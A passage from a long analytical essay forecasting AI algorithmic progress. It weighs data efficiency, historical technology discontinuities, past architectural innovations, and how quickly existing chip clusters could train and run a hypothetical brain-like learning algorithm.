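| Looped layers | 400 billion | 1.7x | About 1.2x the baseline's to reach the same loss |
| Strong weight decay, one model | 200 million | 2.1x | About 1.3×10^19 FLOP |
| Weight decay and an ensemble of five | 200 million | 3.75x | About 1.3×10^20 FLOP |
| Ensemble of saved versions, with two other techniques | 100 million | 12.9x (different baseline) | At least 10^21 FLOP |

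Learning from less data otherwise took much more compute, but the looped model needed only about 16% more chip-hours than the baseline to match it. Its full run took twice as many chip-hours as the baseline's, but it caught up after 58% of the tokens.

None of these systems learned nearly as much as a person would. The strongest system in *q0* answered 49% of ARC-Easy correctly, a multiple-choice test of school science where guessing would score about 25%. It learned from 100 million tokens, about as many as the words a child has heard by age 12 or 13.

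### Substitutes for experience

If people learn quickly because they already know a lot, researchers might be able to give a model a similar advantage before training it on text. The LessWrong essay cites an experiment that first trained a model on cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change according to hidden rules. The model then learned language faster.

In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) reproduced the benefit of training on artificial patterns first, a 5.4% fall in perplexity, but found that it disappeared when they chose better starting values for some of the model's parameters. When they held total compute fixed, using part of it on the patterns never beat using all of it on ordinary text, even when this meant repeating the same 100 million tokens. With extra compute, the patterns helped at 50 million and 100 million tokens, but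 not at a billion. The models also lost much of what they had learned from the patterns once they started training on language.

Another substitute is to have an AI rewrite the available text. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, made 32 rewrites of each document and got a 1.48x gain, or up to 1.80x when they joined the generated passages into one long document. But Llama 3.1 8B, a model trained on trillions of tokens, did the rewriting, so the small model indirectly learned from far more than its own 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues expect the method to work without outside help, given enough compute, but haven't shown it. The gains are probably limited too, since *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes how repeating or paraphrasing a fixed body of text eventually stops helping.

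### Is there a yearly trend?

There is no reliable yearly series for data efficiency. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* comes closest by tracking the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which compute efficiency has improved 1.6x a year. Because the contest limits the model's size, most of the compute savings have to come from training on fewer tokens, so the 1.6x rate also roughly measures gains in data efficiency. At that rate, a 165,000x gap would take about 26 years to close, and a 100x gap about 10. But the 1.6x rate comes from very small models.

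A proper series would train models with each year's best methods on the same 200 million tokens, with ample compute, and compare the results. This needn't be expensive. At the 2025 price quoted earlier, $200,000 for 3×10^23 FLOP, training the five-model ensemble would cost about $90, although finding good settings takes many more runs. The series is missing largely because companies had plenty of new text and little reason to care about learning from less.

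That is starting to change. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while pretraining compute grows fourfold. The Slowrun's tenfold gain within weeks suggests that improvements were easy to find once people looked. They came from combining several known techniques and took a lot of compute, which is how Greenblatt expects new abilities to arrive.

The gradual prediction still has a problem, because an LLM can't reach brain-level efficiency on trillions of tokens unless it is very small. With 10^24 FLOP, a developer could train a model with only about 5 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens, or one with a trillion active parameters on just 170 billion tokens. Reducing training compute will therefore eventually require learning from less data, and the yearly compute multipliers don't show that this has begun. AI could still keep getting more capable in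 the meantime. Patel points out that inefficient training can be profitable because a company spreads its cost over billions of uses.

Byrnes would expect no strong trend, since he thinks LLMs lack the algorithm that makes people learn so efficiently. But there would also be no strong trend if researchers had neglected the problem. The experiments also mostly reduce the data needed by using more compute, whereas Byrnes's algorithm would have to reduce both. The LessWrong essay predicts that this tradeoff will continue, and concludes that training human-level AI will take at least a thousand times more compute than the best gaming card can supply.

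A jump in sample efficiency could also happen on large clusters. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* proposes training models with trillions of parameters on small, varied, carefully filtered datasets, while changing the parameters in unusually large steps. Such a model would perform badly until near the end of training, then start to generalise much as people do. The proposal is speculative. If it worked, the improvement would look sudden, but only organisations that could afford a model of that size could produce it.

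## Past jumps and how new methods entered mainstream models

A sudden jump in AI efficiency would be less surprising if other technologies often jumped. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. For each trend, the researchers calculated how many years of progress each new record represented at the earlier rate. Suppose records had been rising by two units a year, and the last one, set five years ago, was 600 units. A new record of 800 would represent 100 years of progress in five years, which is a 95-year discontinuity.

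AI Impacts called a jump large if it equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate, and robust if it clearly broke with a well-established trend. Of the 38 trends it studied, 20 had a jump of at least ten years, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. Ten events produced all the large, robust jumps.

Twelve out of 38 is 32%, but the share for technology in general must be lower, because the researchers looked for cases that seemed discontinuous and asked other people to suggest more. AI Impacts (2019) says in its notes on method that the sample is probably heavily skewed toward large jumps.

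Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that nobody had compiled with jumps in mind. Working quickly and mostly from Wikipedia articles, Sempere judged that 19 of them had a discontinuity and that 12 of those were big. A commenter from AI Impacts noted that the organization had also studied seven of the technologies Sempere listed as plausible big jumps, and had confirmed three. If the same share of Sempere's 12 held up, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10%, would have had a large, robust jump at some point in their history.

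Sempere also settled on roughly 10%, then raised it to 30% for AI, with a 2% chance in any given year if a jump happens at all. Together, those guesses give a chance of about 5.5% within ten years and 12% within 25 years, which is the far end of Byrnes's time range for the discovery. Sempere admits that the adjustment for AI is a forecaster's intuition.

### What counts as a jump

AI improves so much faster than ships or bridges that a jump of the same size equals far fewer years of progress at the earlier rate. If efficiency grows 3x a year, ten years of progress is a 59,000x gain. A sudden 1,000x gain would equal only 6.3 years of progress, too few for AI Impacts to count it. At 1.3x a year, it would equal 26 years, and it would reach 100 years only if efficiency had been growing by about 7% a year or less. The base rate therefore covers jumps much larger, relative to the earlier trend,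 than the one Byrnes predicts, and smaller jumps are presumably more common.

The size of a jump also depends on the curve researchers expect a trend to follow. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes were growing exponentially. But the growth of warships of the period had been accelerating, and on a curve that includes this acceleration, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. If AI progress is already accelerating, a forecaster who assumes a constant growth rate will likewise exaggerate the next jump.

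Some measures of progress jump much more often than others. AI Impacts grouped its trends by what they measured:

| What the trend measured | Trends | With a jump of 10 years or more | With a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feature of a product, such as the size of a ship | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| A physical quantity, such as the brightness of a light | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| How well a product does its main job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
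| Anything else | 8 | 1 | 1 |

None of the six trends in how well a product does its job had a large jump. This fits Christiano's argument that sudden gains are rare when many people are already trying to improve something. Few shipbuilders wanted the largest possible ship for its own sake, so one determined engineer could easily break the record. AI companies do want models that need less compute, so efficiency is closer to the third row than the first, though six trends are too few to prove much.

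Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump equal to ten years of progress. Chess programs' ratings rose without one from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet did not produce one in image classifiers' error rates in 2012 either, although AI Impacts had only two earlier years of results to compare it with.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic is a better precedent for Byrnes's view. In 1919 a converted bomber crossed at an average of 106 knots, which raised the record speed for carrying a military payload across the ocean by as much as 351 years of progress at the earlier rate. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect this record until one could carry enough fuel to cross, and by then they were far faster than ships. A new learning algorithm could similarly improve for years on toy problems, then overtake LLMs by a wide margin once it could handle language.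 However, people who followed aviation, and not only ocean liners, could see the Atlantic jump coming.

Another commenter on Sempere's post objected that almost any development looks continuous to someone who digs through enough archives. In this view, it matters more whether the people affected had time to react, which the Aztecs did not, even though European ships had improved gradually.

### Testing Byrnes's examples

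In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes lists a few profitable breakthroughs that arguably could have happened many years earlier: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, nuclear chain reactions and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025.

Nuclear weapons were a large jump, which AI Impacts puts about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per weight of explosive. Physicists had known since the early 1900s that atoms held enormous amounts of energy, much as AI researchers know that the brain learns efficiently. The first bomb was built within seven years of the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938. But building it took one of the largest research projects in history, whereas Byrnes expects a small group with a few chips to be enough for the jump in AI. AI Impacts also found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, so a jump in one measure need not appear in another.

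Nuclear weapons probably could not have come much earlier, because nobody understood the necessary physics. Byrnes accepts this but replies that progress in AI may likewise depend on someone first understanding how the cortex learns. That is a fair reply, but it makes nuclear weapons an example of a jump that follows a scientific discovery, not of a profitable opportunity that everyone overlooked.

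Bitcoin is a better example of a small, obscure project. In a 2021 discussion with Christiano, Yudkowsky asked where one could find an earlier cryptocurrency that had all but one of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth as many transactions. But although the invention was sudden, Bitcoin took about four years after its 2009 launch to reach a total value of $1 billion, which gave outsiders time to notice and respond.

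Wheeled suitcases show that people can overlook a simple idea for decades, but not that such an idea can bring a huge gain. A wheeled suitcase is only somewhat more convenient, and the modern upright version arrived more than ten years after the first popular design. The baseball bat is a more interesting case because professional teams have strong reasons to look for any advantage, but a slightly better bat is still a small improvement.

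| Example | Large jump? | Small group? | Rapid effects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bitcoin | No earlier trend to compare | Yes | No |
| Wheeled suitcases | No | Yes | No |

Byrnes predicts all three features together, and none of these examples has all three. His prediction is still possible, but the precedents support its parts only separately.

Byrnes also compared the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. No one had claimed the $1 million prize for a proof, and Byrnes doubted that billions of dollars in research would necessarily have produced one. An algorithm that is hard to find could still be simple, just as many proofs look elegant in hindsight.

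In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic proved the hypothesis with help from Claude, the company's AI (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The problem had been open for 167 years, which fits Byrnes's point that fame and a prize don't guarantee a quick solution. But Byrnes expected LLMs to remain research tools like search engines, and an LLM helped find this proof. If LLMs can also help find the missing algorithm, it will probably arrive when AI is already speeding up research in general.

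Unlike a proof, which fails if one step is missing, a learning algorithm with a missing part may still work well enough to be useful.

### How Go programs passed the human level

Go is the closest AI precedent for the rise that Byrnes expects. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Yudkowsky pointed out that AlphaGo broke the trend in how well computers played Go despite containing very little new technology. A commenter on Sempere's post attributed the break to DeepMind spending far more on Go than anyone before it. If so, a similar break is less likely in a field where companies already spend as much as they can.

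AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, learned entirely by playing against itself. Greenblatt read its progress off a chart in DeepMind's paper. After 15 hours of training, it had an Elo rating of 2,400, about the level of the thousandth-best human. After 40 hours, it had reached 4,000, somewhat above the best human. A gap of 1,600 Elo points means that the stronger player should lose only about one game in 10,000.

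From hour 15 to hour 40, total training compute rose only 2.7x. Greenblatt estimates that this covered about 1.9 standard deviations of human ability, which would make a tenfold increase in compute worth about 4.5:

1.9 / log₁₀(2.7) ≈ 4.5

Greenblatt then considered a larger improvement, from a skilled player two standard deviations above the median to a program 7.5 above it, well beyond any human. At 4.5 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, those 5.5 standard deviations would take about 17x more compute. Greenblatt's own estimate is 30x to 300x, or 3.7 to 2.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

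The estimates differ because a single training run doesn't reliably show how much compute each level of play requires. DeepMind chose one network size for the whole run. A smaller network might have reached a rating of 2,400 with less compute, and a larger one suits play at 4,000 and beyond, so the true compute gap between the levels is probably wider than in this run. Developers also usually make smaller adjustments to a network toward the end of training, which can produce a late burst of improvement. DeepMind's final version used a bigger network and seems to have needed more compute to reach the same ratings.

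In that one run, a program passed the best humans in about a day, but computer Go programs as a whole took many years to advance through the range of human skill.

The order in which DeepMind built its programs supports Greenblatt's view. The original AlphaGo began by imitating human games and combined neural networks with the tree search that earlier Go programs used. DeepMind didn't publish AlphaGo Zero, which needed no human games, until 19 months after the match with Lee. Greenblatt also suspects that the original moved through the human range more slowly than AlphaGo Zero. If a brain-like algorithm follows the same path, people will first see a hybrid that learns partly from human text. But AlphaGo Zero ended up stronger, which fits Byrnes's view that imitation isn't what makes such a system powerful.

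### The transformer, mixture-of-experts and Mamba

Language models also began with a hybrid. In 2014 researchers added attention, which lets a network draw on the most relevant words in a passage instead of relying on a summary of it, to the recurrent networks then used for translation, a family that includes LSTMs. In June 2017 Google researchers removed the recurrent part and kept the attention, creating the transformer. It beat the best earlier translation systems and took a fraction of the computation to train.

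OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT applied the transformer to general language tasks in 2018, and by the time of GPT-3 in 2020 it was the standard design for large language models. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that its advantage kept growing after developers adopted it. The transformer spread more slowly in other fields. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* observed that in image recognition, transformers beat older convolutional networks only once the task was hard enough.

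The transformer is the hardest of these cases for the gradual view to explain, because it replaced the earlier design instead of merging with it. But developers kept almost everything else, including the training text, the goal of predicting the next word, the chips and the basic method of adjusting parameters. They could therefore compare the two designs on the same task and switch as soon as the new one performed better.

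Mixture-of-experts took much longer to catch on. Researchers proposed it in 1991 as a way to divide a problem among several small networks. Google researchers added it to an LSTM language model in early 2017, and others at Google combined it with transformers in 2020. Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a popular open-weight model that used it, in December 2023. By 2025 many leading open-weight models used the method, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Meta's Llama 4.

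The method's 30 years of obscurity could support Byrnes's view, since a useful idea was in print all that time and few people building language models used it. But its adoption didn't produce a visible jump in ability. On 17 April 2024 Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, which uses 39 billion parameters for each token, and a day later Meta released Llama 3-70B, which uses all 70 billion of its parameters. They score 121 and 123 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, a difference well within the margin of error. The method did reduce the compute needed for training, with estimates of the saving ranging from 2x to 20x.

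Two researchers introduced Mamba in December 2023 as an alternative to the transformer. A transformer uses attention to compare each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Mamba reads the text once and keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its work grows only in proportion to the length. But the summary can lose details that attention would find.

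Developers soon mixed the two designs. In March 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs released Jamba, which alternates Mamba layers with attention layers and also uses mixture-of-experts. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models also combine all three. The largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 143 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, compared with 149 for DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier. The scores also reflect differences in data and later training, but there is no sign that adding Mamba produced a jump in ability. Its main attraction is that it processes long texts with less computation.

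### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

The largest recent jump in language models' abilities came from a change in how companies train them after pretraining. In 2022 researchers at Stanford and Google published an early version of the method. They had a language model write out its reasoning, kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, and trained the model on it. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first models to use a method of this general kind at large scale. OpenAI says it trained the series with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the steps a model writes before it answers.

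According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, o1's improvement over its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, didn't come from using a lot more training compute. Kaplan's figures for Anthropic's own capability index, which oaoage reproduces, let readers separate the effect of this training from that of better pretraining:

| Model | Released | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Score on Anthropic's index |
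|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores are 22 points apart. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI pretrained with far more compute, scored only ten points higher than GPT-4o. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from the stages after pretraining, and that pretraining sped up only in 2026.

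How large this jump looks depends on the measure. On Epoch AI's index, the best models without the new training were gaining 6 points a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led in the summer of 2024 with 130 points, and o1-mini scored 136.6 less than three months later. By AI Impacts' method, o1-mini was about ten months ahead of that trend. The full version of o1 scored 142.7 in December, which put it about 1.6 years ahead.

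The jump was far larger on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles that test how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Willison (2024) quotes François Chollet, who created the test, calling o3 a "step-function increase in AI capabilities". The best GPT models rose from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024, and o3 then scored 75.7%. At the earlier rate of 1.25 points a year, the rise from 5% would have taken more than 56 years.

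Part of that difference comes from how the test is scored. A model scores close to zero until it can solve a typical puzzle, so gradual progress below that level hardly shows, just as aeroplanes' speed didn't show in the Atlantic record until they could make the crossing. OpenAI had also trained o3 on the test's public practice puzzles. An index that combines many tests measures general ability better, while the single test shows how suddenly ability can change for someone who depends on one skill.

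### A jump followed by a faster trend

Reasoning training changed the rate of progress as well as the level. Since September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, a little more than twice the rate for models without reasoning training. Progress has also sped up in other technologies after a new method appeared. AI Impacts found that after a new ceramic superconductor appeared in 1987, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 5.7 degrees a year, compared with 0.41 before.

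Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for this break by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and checking how well each curve predicted later models' performance. For three of the measures, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models showed a one-off jump, then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the data don't prove that the change was abrupt.

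The date is uncertain too. An earlier analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the break in its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. The speedup may also be narrower than it looks, because the three measures that accelerated rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. The fourth measure, which gives a model only five attempts to submit working code for unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration, although it had little data from before the change.

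Rivals copied the method quickly. Epoch AI calculates that o1 led its index for a little over three months, while GPT-4 had led for about a year. Developers could easily add reasoning training to an existing model, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, scored 133.1. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to the same base model to produce R1, which was released on 20 January 2025 and scored 139.7. This gain of 6.6 points took 25 days, but would have taken more than a year at the earlier pace of 6 points a year.

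The method spread sooner than the faster progress did. Anthropic released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, but nostalgebraist dates Anthropic's speed-up to late that year. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to June 2026. These rates are based on only a few models, but they suggest that copying the basic idea took months and learning to exploit it fully took more than a year.

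When Anthropic sped up, it caught up with OpenAI and took the lead, but the industry's rate of progress didn't double again.

### How much the record supports absorption

When the four methods entered mainstream AI, no broad measure of ability jumped by ten years' worth of progress. Each method depended on techniques developers were already using.

| Method | Early form | Combined with existing models | Common use | Effect |
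|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Attention, 2014 | Attention added to recurrent networks, 2014 | About 2020 | Estimated 77x efficiency gain in 2017, 352x in 2023 |
| Mixture-of-experts | 1991 | LSTMs in 2017, transformers in 2020 | 2023–2025 | Estimated 2x to 20x efficiency gain |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | 2022 | Large pretrained models, 2024 | 2025 | About ten months of progress at once, then more than twice the earlier pace |
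| Mamba | 2023 | Transformers, 2024 | Some models by 2026 | Mainly cheaper processing of long texts |

This is good evidence that developers will absorb the next improvement if it resembles these. Reasoning training merged easily with existing models and still doubled the pace of progress, which shows that an absorbed method can also bring rapid change.

Four cases are too few to show that an exception is very unlikely, though. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a probability from a few observations, adds one to the number of exceptions and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. With no exceptions in four cases, the chance that the next method is an exception is 1 in 6. If the transformer counts as an exception because it replaced the LSTM, the chance is 1 in 3.

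The sample is also biased toward methods that were easy to add to existing models. AI companies test new ideas by adding them to the models they have, so an idea that can't work that way usually fails or is never tested. The history of successful additions to language models is therefore weak evidence about how many powerful methods researchers have missed for this reason.

All four methods work with a network that learns from human text, and reasoning training works only because pretraining has already given the model some chance of finding the right answer. Byrnes's algorithm would instead build its own understanding from scratch, so it might have no use for a pretrained model, and developers might find no part of the algorithm worth adding to one.

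AlphaGo is the best reason to doubt this. Self-play doesn't need human examples either, but DeepMind used them in the first successful version of AlphaGo because they gave good results sooner. Developers working on a brain-like algorithm would have the same incentive and far more human examples. But human examples and self-play were unusually easy to combine in Go, because human players and the program chose from the same legal moves. Nobody knows whether text could give a brain-like system a similar start.

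The Go and language cases also suggest that a hybrid of old and new methods could give early warning of a jump. Attention improved translation systems almost three years before the transformer dropped the older network, and the AlphaGo that learned from human games came 19 months before the published version that didn't. If Greenblatt is right, a hybrid will beat ordinary LLMs while the new algorithm alone is still worse than they are. Byrnes expects the hybrid to be no better than an LLM, in which case there would be no such warning.

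## How quickly existing chips could run a new algorithm

Anyone who discovers a much more efficient algorithm won't have to wait for new data centres. The chips that companies have already bought for language models could train many systems at 10^24 FLOP each, the central estimate for the brain's computation over a human lifetime. How soon the algorithm has large effects depends on how well it runs on those chips and who controls them.

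Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100s. New chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

| Chips at the end of 2025 | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| World, sold | 20 million |
| World, running | 12–16 million |
| Google, owned | About 5 million |
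| OpenAI, used across all sites | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic, used across all sites | 1 million or more |
| xAI's two Colossus data centres in Memphis | 550,000 |
| Amazon's Indiana campus, used by Anthropic | 500,000 |

The world total tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. That would put 36 to 48 million in operation by the end of 2026. xAI plans to expand one of its Memphis sites to about 1.4 million.

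### From chips to training time

Dividing the training compute by the working speed of the whole cluster gives the length of a training run:

time = training compute / (number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed achieved)

An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. Its 8-bit rating, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to compare chips, is about twice as high. Large training runs usually achieve 30% to 55% of the rated speed, so 40% is a reasonable assumption. For 10,000 chips,

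10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4×10^18 FLOP/s

10^24 / (4×10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

Byrnes's guess of 2×10^22 FLOP for a brain-like algorithm would take 5,000 seconds, or 83 minutes.

| Chips | 2×10^22 FLOP (Byrnes's guess) | 10^24 FLOP (human lifetime) | 10^27 FLOP (frontier run of 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 days | 7.9 years | 7,900 years |
| 1,000 | 14 hours | 29 days | 79 years |
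| 10,000 | 83 minutes | 2.9 days | 7.9 years |
| 500,000 | 100 seconds | 83 minutes | 58 days |

Ten thousand chips are less than 0.1% of those running at the end of 2025. However, the time they would take depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's compute. It ranges from 42 minutes at 10^22 FLOP to 289 days at 10^26 FLOP, the two ends of the range derived from Carlsmith's figures.

A similar calculation gives the number of trained copies that could run at once. A million chips at 40% use supply 4×10^20 FLOP/s. If each copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s to think at human speed, those chips could run 400,000 copies. They could run 40 million if each copy needs 10^13 FLOP/s, but only 4,000 if each needs 10^17. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of copies. At 40% use, sixteen million H100s could run 100 million copies only if each needed at most 6.4×10^13 FLOP/s,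 which is in the lower part of Carlsmith's range.

### What could slow it down

Memory may limit the number of copies more than arithmetic does. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. If the algorithm stores one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, a single copy fills 1,250 chips, and a million chips hold 800 copies instead of the 400,000 that arithmetic alone would allow. LLM companies avoid this problem by letting many users share one stored set of parameters. Copies of a brain-like AI would keep learning, so their parameters would diverge unless developers regularly merged them.

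The chips also have to read those parameters from memory. Suppose each of 10^14 synapses passes one signal a second, and each signal requires reading one byte. A copy running at human speed then reads 100 terabytes a second. An H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second, so the copy needs about 30 chips to read the parameters, compared with 2.5 for the arithmetic. On these assumptions, a million chips could provide the equivalent of about 33,000 people thinking at normal speed, by running 800 copies that are each about 40 times faster than a person.

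A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argued that memory traffic is a better measure of computing power than FLOP, and passed on a chatbot's unchecked estimate that matching one brain takes 5,000 chips. That seems high but not absurd, because chips fetch memory in blocks of at least 32 bytes. If the algorithm needed only one byte from each block, the number of chips needed would rise from 30 to about 1,000. The commenter also pointed out that the brain's many long-distance connections let a signal reach almost any cell in a few steps. To imitate this, a model spread over a thousand chips would have to send data between them constantly. Epoch AI likewise warns that its conversions between chips are most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit.

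Existing chips also suit some algorithms much better than others. An H100 reaches 10^15 FLOP/s only when it multiplies large blocks of numbers, which is most of what a transformer does. For ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, it is rated at about 6.7×10^13 FLOP/s, or 15 times lower. On 10,000 chips, an algorithm limited to this arithmetic would need 43 days instead of 2.9 for a lifetime's computation, a delay that would inconvenience a large company but not stop it.

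Learning that has to happen in sequence would be a more serious obstacle, because extra chips don't help if each lesson depends on the one before. A system would have to learn about 4,000 times faster than a person to fit 32 years of experience into 2.9 days, and about 200,000 times faster to fit it into 83 minutes. Byrnes assumes a speedup of at least 100x, partly from faster thinking and partly from many copies learning in parallel. At 100x, 20 years of learning would take 73 days, so the two weeks that Byrnes expects would require about 500x. AlphaStar shows that parallel learning can work, since it played 10,000 lifetimes of StarCraft in far less than one lifetime. But computers can run many games of StarCraft at once, and practice with physical robots or real customers would be slower.

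These training times also assume that the first attempt succeeds. If researchers need 100 full-scale runs to get the algorithm right, those runs would take 10,000 chips 290 days at 10^24 FLOP per run, but only six days at 2×10^22 FLOP per run. A team with ten chips could complete only 12 of the 2×10^22 FLOP runs in two years, so it would have to learn most of what it needed from smaller experiments.

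Most AI chips are already being used for other work. OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's running AI chips at the end of 2025, and the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, other companies' models and programs for making images or video. Even a company that owns chips may not be able to reassign them quickly. Google DeepMind had access to between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI, while Google rented out its other chips or used them elsewhere.

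Still, companies can rent large clusters, even from competitors. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. A small team would need far fewer chips. Three days on 10,000 chips would cost about $670,000 at the 2025 price quoted earlier, or $870,000 after the 30% rise in rental prices that Epoch AI reports for 2026.

The table considers a team of perhaps 20 engineers with a few million dollars.

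| Obstacle | Could the team overcome it within weeks? |
|---|---|
| Getting 10,000 chips for three days | Probably, if a cloud company has them free |
| Writing software for an unfamiliar algorithm | Usually, if multiplying large blocks of numbers is most of the work |
| Too little memory on each chip | Partly, by storing parameters less precisely or using more chips |
| Slow reading from memory | Only if the algorithm can reuse what it reads, since new chips take years |
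| Learning that must happen in sequence | No, if the order really matters |
| A hundred failed full-scale runs | Yes at 2×10^22 FLOP (about $1.7 million), no at 10^24 (about $87 million) |

A modest team could therefore move very quickly if Byrnes is right about the compute and the algorithm is similar enough to today's algorithms to run well on today's chips. If the algorithm needs a whole lifetime's computation or a lot of memory traffic, a large company has a big advantage.

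### How large clusters could soften the arrival

The same clusters could also make the new algorithm viable earlier. In Greenblatt's account, a method first becomes viable at enormous scale, while it is still inefficient. In 100 days, 500,000 chips perform about 1.7×10^27 FLOP and ten chips perform 3.5×10^22, a ratio of 50,000. If the algorithm's efficiency improves 3x a year, the owner of the large cluster can train a system of any given ability almost ten years before a team with ten chips can. At 10x a year, the lead is 4.7 years. If the largest cluster had only 10,000 chips, the lead at 3x a year would be 6.3 years. Larger clusters therefore leave more time between the first version, which needs enormous compute, and one that a small team can train.

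An inefficient version would also be less disruptive. If it needed 1,000 times the brain's computing power, a million chips could run 400 copies instead of 400,000. Companies and governments could study a few hundred copies before millions existed.

Runs on large clusters can provide early warning of a new algorithm only if someone tries the algorithm while it is still inefficient. A run of 10^27 FLOP would occupy half a million chips for two months, and no company will commit that much to a method that looks irrelevant. Byrnes expects the algorithm to look irrelevant until researchers have made it efficient. In that case, the clusters will be available to run it, but no earlier run will have provided a warning. A run of 10^25 FLOP would take the same cluster only 14 hours, but a company would still need a promising small-scale result before trying it.

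### When an idea arrives late

Large clusters would make the arrival more abrupt if the discovery were scale-dependent, meaning its advantage grows with the size of the training run. Forethought observes that an idea that gives a 3x improvement if found today might give 100x if found years later, when training runs are larger.

The earlier example, in which the multiplier doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the new method breaks even with the old one at 10^19 FLOP, and a company with 500,000 chips discovers it in 2026.

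| Size of training run (FLOP) | Time on 500,000 chips | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 5 seconds | 4x |
| 10^23 | 8 minutes | 16x |
| 10^25 | 14 hours | 63x |
| 10^27 | 58 days | 250x |

A run of about 1.4×10^25 FLOP, which takes less than a day, would match the company's best existing model. Two months later, the company would have a model that the old method would have needed 250 times as much compute to produce. At 3x a year, that is five years of progress. By Gundlach and colleagues' estimates, the transformer's advantage took six years to grow from 77x to 352x, because companies had to build the clusters as they went.

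However, an idea this powerful would be hard to miss, because it would already be four times better than the standard method at 10^21 FLOP, a size that many laboratories can afford. An idea that broke even only at 10^24 could stay hidden, because researchers who tried it at 10^21 would find it eight times worse. But at 10^27 it would be only eight times better. An idea with this slope can't be both well hidden and hugely valuable at today's frontier, so a large surprise would require a steeper slope or an idea that nobody has thought of.

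Byrnes has the second possibility in mind. Forethought also suggests that new kinds of improvement may become available only at larger scales, as reinforcement learning for reasoning perhaps did. In that case, researchers could not have found the improvement much earlier, and they would find it soon after clusters grew large enough. Forethought concludes that limiting the size of training runs would slow progress more than people had thought, and that trying to hold back algorithms while clusters keep growing would probably fail.

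### How automated research could shorten the gradual path

A long series of small improvements can also happen quickly if AI systems do the research. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined whether this was already happening at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found Anthropic's models improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current speedup to AI assistance. METR's estimate of the speedup ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes other companies' models.

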